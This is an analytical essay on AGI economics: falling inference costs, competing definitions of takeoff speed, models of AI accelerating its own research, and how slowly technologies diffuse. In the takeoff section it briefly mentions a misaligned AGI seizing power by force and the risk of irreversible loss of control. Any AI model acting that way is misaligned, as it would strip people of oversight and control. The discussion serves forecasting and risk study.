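One reason for the gap is that the index averages over all the models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. This explains only part of it, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among fairly capable models, and that price fell only 37% a year, or 57% with a stricter standard of ability. The result also depends heavily on how the index measures ability. When he removed benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated fall in price became smaller. But in a subset of 56 models with usage data for 2025, the price fell sevenfold in a year, and over 20-fold when he gave more weight to the models used most.

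Zhu's data do not establish that the price of a completed task has fallen, but they are only weak evidence that it hasn't. He had a single count of each model's tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman used to estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

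| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price at a fixed score | 2021 to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing a task | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at a fixed score | 2024 to 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Average token price at fixed ability | 2025 to 2026 | 1.7-fold |

An employer who wants to replace an employee cares about the lowest price for finishing the job, so the estimates of 5- to 13-fold are the best guide. These estimates still rely on benchmarks, and a model that matches an older one on a test may not match it at work. Zhu's results are a reason to lean towards the lower end of the range, especially if the pause in early 2026 continues.

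He also found that the price of a particular model dropped only about 7% a year after its release. Progress came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. The first AGI might therefore never become cheap. Its maker would more likely keep its price the same and then sell a smaller, cheaper model that could do the same work.

### Puzzles at $3,000 and at 52 cents

The largest fall in cost is on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Each task shows a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3, whose versions scored between 76% and 88%, according to Forethought, while the earlier o1 models scored at most 32%. The preview used up to 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Gundlach and colleagues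 put the most expensive version at about $3,000 per task.

By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at $0.52 per task, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The cost per task had fallen more than 5,000-fold in a little over a year, while the score rose.

This is much faster than any of the general trends, partly because the starting point was so wasteful. OpenAI wanted to see how high o3 could score, with little regard for cost, and a cheaper version of the model had already reached 76%. Developers also had over a year to work on a well-known kind of puzzle. A whole job is much more varied, so the cost of doing it would probably fall more slowly. But the first AGI might start out similarly wasteful. If a developer announces AGI based on a demonstration with almost unlimited computation, the cost of that demonstration will be a poor guide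 to what the same work costs a year later.

### From $1,000 an hour to $30

Suppose that the first AGI costs $1,000 an hour to run and that a comparable human worker costs $30. If the cost falls by a factor r each year, the time until the AGI is as cheap as the worker is

years = ln(1,000 / 30) / ln(r).

| Yearly fall in cost | Years to reach $30 |
|---|---|
| 50-fold, slightly above Epoch AI's rate for GPT-4's science score | 0.9 |
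| 13-fold | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.5 |
| 5-fold | 2.2 |
| 1.7-fold, Zhu's average | 6.9 |
| 1.3-fold, better hardware alone | 13 |

The starting price matters less than how fast it falls. At a fivefold yearly fall, an AGI that began at $10,000 an hour would reach $30 only 1.4 years later than one that began at $1,000. If progress in algorithms stopped and only chips improved, an AGI could remain more expensive than most workers for over a decade, which is roughly the scenario Allyn-Feuer and Sanders envision. To get below $25 an hour by 2043, their deadline, an AGI that started at $1,000 could arrive as late as 2040 at the fivefold rate, but would have to arrive by about the end of 2028 with hardware improvements alone.

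The calculation estimates the cost of running an AGI, but the price customers pay could differ. Once an AGI could do a $30 job for $10, many firms would want it, and there might not be enough chips to serve them all. The developer could then charge close to the human wage until somebody built more data centres or a rival offered the same thing for less. Even at $1,000 an hour, an AGI would have some buyers from the start. A working year of 2,000 hours would cost $2 million, less than AI companies have paid some of their most sought-after researchers.

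The number of copies a developer could run would rise more slowly than the price would fall. If each copy needed 1,000 times more inference compute than Karnofsky's argument assumes, a fourfold yearly gain from hardware and algorithms would take about five years to make up the difference. If the developer's spending on hardware also grew 2.5 times a year, the rate in Genewein and colleagues' estimates, it would take three years. A developer could therefore have thousands of human-level workers in the first year and millions a few years later.

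The developer's newest models would keep improving in the meantime. By the time human-level work cost $30 an hour, the developer would probably be selling a more capable model at a much higher price, just as it sells new models alongside cheaper ones today. An AGI of ordinary ability could therefore be surpassed by a better one before it became cheap enough for ordinary work.

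## What an ordinary first AGI implies for takeoff speed

How soon a better AGI would surpass the first depends on takeoff speed, a term people use for at least three different lengths of time, so two forecasters can agree on every date in a scenario and still disagree about whether its takeoff is fast.

### Three definitions of takeoff speed

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would be fast by current standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and world output now grows at about 3%. People who expect a slow takeoff may still think it will be dangerous or come soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who has long expected gradual takeoff, now sees "meaningful risk" of an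 irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term.

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, whether or not they do, and that there are enough chips to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who now does the work. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

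Bostrom defines takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, so his period starts roughly where Davidson's ends. Suppose AI could do a fifth of cognitive work in 2028 and all of it in 2034, and that superintelligence follows six months later. Suppose also that regulation and habit hold growth in world output to 3% a year until 2045.

| Definition | Clock starts | Clock stops | Takeoff in this example |
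|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | 6 years |
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | 6 months |
| Christiano | Output first doubles in four years | Output first doubles in one year | Not started by 2045 |

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff (how quickly AI's abilities grow) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects on the world grow). Regulation could hold back the effects of a rapid improvement for decades. But the effects could also grow faster than the abilities if firms adopt more advanced AIs with shorter delays. In the extreme case, AI would have almost no economic effect until a misaligned AGI took power by force.

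The steam engines and electric motors that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss are evidence for a slow impact takeoff, but they provide little evidence about how long an AGI inside a laboratory would stay ordinary.

### What an ordinary start rules out

Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves around the time the first AGI arrives, so an ordinary first AGI rules out only an instant jump from below human level to far above it. The first laser was feeble, but light sources then improved faster than they ever had, and AGI could follow the same course.

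In Davidson's model, AI approaches AGI gradually, but takeoff is fast. AI's abilities grow smoothly with "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He guesses that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

He first estimates that takeoff would take eight years, assuming that effective compute grows about threefold a year and AI doesn't help with research. A more careful simulation without AI's help gives 12 years, and including that help cuts it to five. When he varies all the uncertain inputs, the median falls to about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

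Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would then follow in less than a year. AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and the efficiency of AI software already doubles about once a year. If ten times the effort made research ten times as fast, software would double in efficiency every five weeks and improve about a thousandfold in a year.

This guess relies on AGI being cheap to run. Davidson calculates that renting enough chips to match a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, using an estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. That brain estimate is 100,000 times lower than the low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. Like Ord, Davidson allows that the first AI to do a valuable task may be very expensive. In that case, the more meaningful date is when automating the task becomes profitable.

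### How AI could speed up its own development

AI workers could improve AI software, and better software would let the same chips run more AI workers, or smarter ones, which could improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because developers can use improved software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's co-authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

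None of the older feedback loops that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list led to runaway progress, but Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could replace people in a growing share of the research. The chip design language Verilog made designers faster, but running more copies of it could not replace them.

Adding workers doesn't speed up research in proportion, because they duplicate one another's efforts and some steps have to wait for others. As a worked example, suppose that research speed is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power 0.4, that an AI worker is as good as a human one, and that a developer has 1,000 human researchers. Then

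speed-up = ((1,000 + AI workers) / 1,000)^0.4.

If 3,000 AI workers join the staff, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.4, or about 1.7, and a year's progress takes seven months. If 3 million join, research speeds up by a factor of about 25, and a year's progress takes two weeks.

These are roughly the numbers of copies a developer could run if human-level work took a great deal of computation or very little. The same ordinary AGI might therefore make a modest difference to research or transform it, depending on how much computation it needs. The speed-ups also depend heavily on the exponent, which is an assumption. With 0.7 instead of 0.4, they would be 2.6 and about 270.

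### When progress would keep accelerating

The 25-fold speed-up in the example is only the starting pace. It rises afterwards if better software adds to the workforce faster than new ideas become harder to find. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research group, use a standard equation from the economics of growth,

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is the level of software, R is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort and was 0.4 in the example. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

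Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. It means that doubling the total research input must more than double software efficiency, so that the larger AI workforce can more than supply the next doubling of input.

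Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research labour has grown. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses yearly growth of 2.51-fold in efficiency and 2.36-fold in staff. The ratio of their logarithms is 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with two 2025 Forethought estimates (Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden) and with work by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Ho and Whitfill (2025). The last column of the table is 2^r.

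| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Gain in efficiency when research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.8-fold |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 2.1-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.3-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 2.4-fold |
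| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.7-fold |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 | 2- to 16-fold |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. Using figures from Ho and Whitfill, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half of full automation if r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there are no other bottlenecks.

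Experiments are one possible bottleneck, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It's unclear whether experiments have to grow that way, since researchers can sometimes predict from very small ones what will work in large models.

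The time it takes to produce each new generation of AI may also limit takeoff speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more. If every generation needed a three-month run, there could be only four generations a year, however many AI workers the developer had. Growth could still be faster than exponential, though, and developers can improve a model after its main training without starting again.

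A takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's definition without r exceeding 1. Suppose β is 0.5 in the worked example, so r is 0.8, and software would double in efficiency once a year at the human researchers' initial pace. With 3 million AI workers at the start, the pace would fall from 25 to about 12 times normal by the time software had improved a thousandfold, but that improvement would take only about seven months. With 3,000 AI workers at the start, it would take about nine years.

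The calculation leaves out experiments and training time, so seven months is probably too short. It still illustrates the general point in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

### What the 2026 measurements found

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research is done by Claude, its own model. The company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. By this index, Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe "led" work as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Outsiders can't check the ratings, because Anthropic published only the totals.

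Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. For research to go twice as fast in this way, AI would have to do half of it. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar threshold, writing that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time would have to revise their assumptions if AI substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

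Other measures have risen faster, but they measure progress less directly. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The amount of code each engineer added per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but an engineer can add eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI, which is an input to research rather than a result of it, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart described by Willison (2026).

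Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out from such figures whether the feedback loop can already sustain an acceleration by itself. They estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled. For this pace to continue without more people or chips, better AI would have to triple research productivity each time algorithmic efficiency tripled. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point would have to make research about 15% more productive, since seven such gains compound to nearly threefold.

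They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, which compounds to only 1.8-fold over seven points. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, while Anthropic reported a gain of about fourfold for one of its models. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

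METR has also tried to measure AI's contribution to a specific research task. The Decoder reports that METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants made training 33 times faster over 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work and cost about $2,500, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. AI agents had so far contributed little to the contest.

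A possible reason is that few easy improvements were left by then. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. The robot helps a lot in a fresh orchard, but much less once pickers have stripped the lower branches. Progress might therefore speed up when a developer first puts an AI to work, then slow down until a more capable model can make the harder improvements.

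In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. He argues that a lasting acceleration needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI still can't do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the developer has to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

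To estimate how fast capability is growing, Tadepalli combined METR's trend in time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. This gives a value of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of one. The value for efficiency is 1.07. He then ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and both values exceeded one in 49% of them. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published estimates. His model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

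Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly and in 85% of the fifth where efficiency improved fastest. So if the first AGI is ordinary in ability, the speed of takeoff may depend more on how quickly its running cost falls than on how quickly its ability improves.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. It titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

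### Bottlenecks inside and outside the laboratory

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about what AI models will be able to do, but he guesses that they will raise annual economic growth by only half a percentage point. His *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) argues that governments and other inefficient institutions already make up much of the economy and will adopt AI slowly. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks slow regulatory approval would limit the benefit of faster medical research. He also expects the people who work with AIs to hold them back, much as a basketball team's worst defender can determine how many points it concedes.

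An economy that grows at 2.5% a year instead of 2% doubles in 28 years instead of 35, which would not count as a takeoff by Christiano's definition.

Davidson agrees that physical bottlenecks can be severe. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. But Cowen's argument is mainly about impact takeoff. An AI company can use one model to build the next without waiting for a drug regulator to approve it or for other firms to adopt it. Cunningham and colleagues show that this research loop requires only the "narrow" abilities that improve AI software. AI software could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while the rest of the economy grew much as before.

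It is less clear how far a capability takeoff would speed up other technologies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Chan and colleagues, however, think even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulations take time.

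Cowen's point about the weakest member of a team also applies inside an AI company. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If AI can do most research tasks but can't choose which experiments to run, progress is limited by how fast a few human researchers can choose them, however many copies of the AI are running. An AGI could have this weakness under the "most tasks" definition but not under the stricter one, so takeoff should be faster if it starts from an AGI that meets the stricter definition.

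Some gains from AI research will also run out. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part becomes the bottleneck. An ordinary first AGI might start such a spurt and then stay modestly above human level for a while.

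The economy does affect the research loop, because revenue from better AI pays for more chips, which eases the shortage that the software models take as fixed. If customers were slow to adopt an ordinary AGI, its developer would have less revenue to spend on chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors fund most of AI companies' spending, so slow adoption would delay takeoff mainly if those investors lost patience.

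## How long adoption takes after a technology works

Investors who pay for AI companies' chips are partly betting on how soon customers will want what those chips produce. Most past technologies came into widespread use decades after the first working version. The share of possible users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and flattening as it approaches its ceiling.

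### The S-shaped curve

The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function,

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where K is the share that eventually adopts, t is the year, m is the year in which adoption reaches half of K, and r is the growth rate. If everyone eventually adopts, the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor, e^r, every year. The odds are 1 to 9 when 10% have adopted and 9 to 1 when 90% have, which is an 81-fold increase. The time between the two is therefore

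years from 10% to 90% = ln(81) / r ≈ 4.4 / r.

A growth rate of 0.44 a year gives ten years, and 0.15 gives about thirty.

*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) gives several explanations for the slow start. One is that people learn about a technology mainly from its users, so word spreads slowly while there are few of them. Another is that potential users differ in what they would gain or pay, so some find it worthwhile long before others do. News of AGI would reach almost everybody within days, so ignorance would not delay adoption for long. Differences in what firms would pay might not delay it for long either, because if the price of an AGI's work fell fivefold each year, it would drop from $1,000 an hour to $10 in about three years.

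Adopting a technology costs a firm more than the purchase price. Hall (2004) points out in *Innovation and Diffusion* that the firm is choosing between adopting now and adopting later. It can't recover what it spends on training staff and changing its systems, and it doesn't know how large the benefits will be, so waiting can make sense even when the technology would probably be profitable. With AI, firms have another reason to wait, because a better or cheaper model usually comes out within months.

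Hall also cites the sociologist Everett Rogers, who thought adoption depends on how much better the new thing is, how well it fits existing habits, how complicated it is, how easily people can try it, and how easily they can judge the results. A firm could rent an AGI for an afternoon to try it, but would need a year to see how well it handled a year-long project.

In a 1957 study of hybrid maize in the American Midwest, the economist Zvi Griliches found that differences in expected profit helped explain why farmers adopted it faster in some states than in others. Adoption also started at different times because suppliers first had to adapt the seed to each area. Older technologies also tend to improve when they face competition from a new one, as sailing ships did in the age of steam. An AGI would compete with people using cheaper, weaker AI, and that combination is also improving.

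### How long technologies took to reach each country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The estimated delay fell by about four years for every ten years later a technology was invented.

Later work with more technologies gives similar averages. Comin and Mestieri found an average of 44 years across 25 technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, found an average of 41 years across 31 technologies in 139 countries. The table gives some of their results.

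| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These lags run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, which can happen long before most people there use it. The researchers mostly infer the arrival date from the shape of the early usage curve. Fink and colleagues kept only the 57% of their estimates that were plausible and precise.

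The shortest lags in the table are also misleadingly short. The data end in 2023, so the longest possible lag for a network launched in 2009 is 14 years, and the average leaves out countries that were still waiting. For mobile networks, the data count people within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. 4G also came to places that already had phone companies, masts and customers, whereas solar power and electric cars needed a lot of new equipment. Electric cars took more than twice as long as personal computers, which date from the same year.

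Fink and colleagues fitted a trend in which the adoption lag is about 77 years for a technology invented in 1820 and falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. Extended to 2026, the trend gives a lag of about eight years. AGI delivered as software could probably have a much shorter lag, since it could reach new countries over the internet as soon as its developer allowed.

The arrival of a technology is a poor guide to how heavily people use it. Comin and Mestieri explain that the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter even if only one of its workers uses the technology. An alternative is to measure the amount of use, such as card payments per person instead of the share of people who own a card. By this kind of measure, the logistic curve fits badly in 53% of the 3,921 cases researchers could check, often because use keeps growing instead of levelling off at a fixed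 ceiling. The 4.4 / r rule can therefore help predict how many firms will use AI at all, but not how much of their work AI will do.

### Why factories gained little from electric motors at first

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that worked long before factories widely adopted it. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how, in a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a steel shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Electric motors were driving some factory machinery by about 1883, but in 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

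The economic historian Paul David (1990) noted that electricity's share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. He also pointed out that 1900 was as far from Edison's first power stations as 1990 was from the first microprocessors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. These figures lie close to a single logistic curve with a growth rate of about 0.15 per year, which takes about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

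Owners had good reason to wait because their old factories still worked. Many added electric motors to their existing equipment, using each one to turn a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, kept the belts and much of the old layout. The alternative, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor and paid off best in a new building.

A factory without overhead shafts to support could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order that materials passed through them, and could change one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the energy savings less important than the extra output that factories got from the same labour and capital.

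The benefits appeared in the productivity figures only in the 1920s. For about three decades before that, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, investment was strong in the 1920s, and mass immigration from Europe had ended. Inflation-adjusted industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and kept their workers longer. A cheap, reliable motor might have spread faster if these changes had come sooner.

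A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles a factory that used group drive. But most office work requires less equipment than factory work, and a firm can change how it handles invoices without putting up a new building. So the most expensive obstacle to electrification is weaker for AI in offices, though it would still apply to AI that runs factories or laboratories.

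### Would reaching AGI change anything by itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will follow the slow pattern of electricity. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which divides progress into four stages:

- invention, such as a new way to train models
- innovation, in which developers turn a model into a product for a particular use
- adoption, in which people and firms decide to use the product
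- diffusion, in which organisations, laws and norms change to make good use of it

They use "diffusion" more narrowly than most economists, who apply it to the whole process by which a technology spreads. Each stage depends on the ones before it, but developers also need to learn from real use to improve their inventions.

AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of training because it could learn entirely by playing against itself. Most work can't be learned that way. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems like these to slow each round of improvement to the pace at which customers can safely try the products.

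The 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* concludes that reaching AGI would not trigger anything by itself. If a company announced that it had built one, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently the next day. People would still have to build useful products, train workers, reorganise firms and settle the legal questions, which took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. However clever an AI is, it also can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless society lets it run experiments on people. And as AI automates some tasks, people will move to tasks that it can't yet do.

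Part of this conclusion follows from the AGI Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, a much better version of OpenAI's o3 that meets some definitions of AGI but still can't learn new skills from experience and fails badly at many real tasks. That system would need a lot of help from its customers, but one that could do every cognitive task could also design products, write training materials and plan a reorganisation. They allow one important exception, that AI might greatly speed up its own development and have some sudden effects even if widespread use came slowly, but they think this could happen before or after AGI.

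Robin Hanson makes a similar forecast without considering what AI models can do. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* on Overcoming Bias ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology), he argues that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have large effects because firms had to reorganise around them. By a large effect he means a noticeable change in economic growth or in the share of people who work, so a billion chatbot users alone would not count as one. Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he fell for the hype of that period. He counts four booms in stocks and in enthusiasm for automation since 1900, and expects the current one to end in a bust like the others.

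A reader supported Hanson by pointing to the stock market. OpenAI was then worth $300 billion and the other private AI companies perhaps $200 billion, which the reader thought too little if an industrial revolution was going to happen within ten years. This evidence has since shifted against Hanson. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors could be wrong, as they were in 2000, but anyone who treated the lower valuation as evidence should also give the higher one some weight.

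Hanson's reference class also contains only a few technologies, none of which could have done any of the reorganising that adoption required. Ignoring the technical details is a sensible way to avoid hype, but it leaves out what might be the most important difference, that an AGI might be able to do some of the reorganising itself.

### AGI as a new employee

A new employee reads the manuals, learns the software, asks colleagues questions and becomes useful within weeks or months, without the company redesigning the office. Employers take on millions of people this way every month. An AGI that could do the same would avoid much of the delay that held back electric motors. Second Thoughts suggests that supporters of fast timelines would make a similar argument, that AI would adapt to the job instead of the job having to change.

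A firm would also need to train only one copy of an AGI. The AGI would need no desk or factory, since it could arrive over networks and through software that people already use. The management researcher Andrew McAfee, whom Hanson quotes, expects generative AI to spread faster than steam or electricity because these networks and software already exist and people can instruct it in ordinary language.

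Hanson replies that getting economic value from AI takes much more than language and an internet connection, and that many who have tried have found it hard. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that firms could drop AI agents into human jobs without careful testing. Much of what a new employee learns is also not written down, and trade secrets and privacy rules could keep some of the rest from an AI.

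These objections apply most strongly to the uneven AGI that the "most tasks" definition allows. If it couldn't learn on the job, someone would have to write down the information it needed and check its work, and the firm would redesign jobs around its weaknesses. An AGI that learned as well as a person could overcome most of these difficulties, but it would still have to wait for regulators, for insurers and for customers who wanted a track record. A mediocre first AGI would therefore probably spread more slowly than a brilliant one, even if both cost the same.

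Competition could force hesitant firms to adopt AI. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that nimble startups or lightly regulated countries would adopt it early and outcompete everyone else, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws. If an AGI let a new firm do the same work at a tenth of the cost, the market could change before the established firms finished reorganising. The change would be slower in fields such as medicine, where newcomers also need licences.

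### What the figures for current AI measure

ChatGPT reached about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven, less than four years after OpenAI released it in November 2022. This confirms that software can spread very quickly over existing networks. But someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day at work. In an August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Use at work has probably increased a good deal since.

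Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026, according to one question in a Census Bureau survey. If adoption follows a logistic curve and every firm eventually adopts AI, this rise implies a growth rate of about 0.38 a year, and going from 10% to 90% of firms would take roughly 12 years. Half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2029 and 90% by about 2035.

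This is about two and a half times as fast as the electrification of American factories, but the estimate is rough, since rounding in the two percentages alone allows anything from 9 to 16 years. The comparison also overstates AI's relative speed, because the electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, while the Census figures count a firm as an adopter even if it barely uses AI.

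Large firms seem to be moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take seven to eight years. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their profits stayed at 37%.

AI's effect on profits may have grown even though the share of firms reporting one stayed flat, since the firms that already benefited may have benefited more. Competition can also lead firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. But if agents could already take over jobs as easily as a good recruit, the share of firms seeing some profit from them should have risen. An earlier McKinsey survey, cited in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), found that more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no "tangible" effect on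 company-wide profit. That survey used a different standard, so the two surveys can't establish a trend.

Baily and colleagues report an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant completed tasks almost 56% faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

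Releases may have risen less than coding output because coding is only part of the work needed for a release. Suppose it takes 36% of that work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while testing, review and deciding what to build take as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so releases rise by 30%. The real shares are unknown, and the 2.8 reflects the largest effect found, a 180% increase, not the average. The downloads suggest a different limit, which is that demand for software doesn't necessarily grow just because developers can produce more of it.

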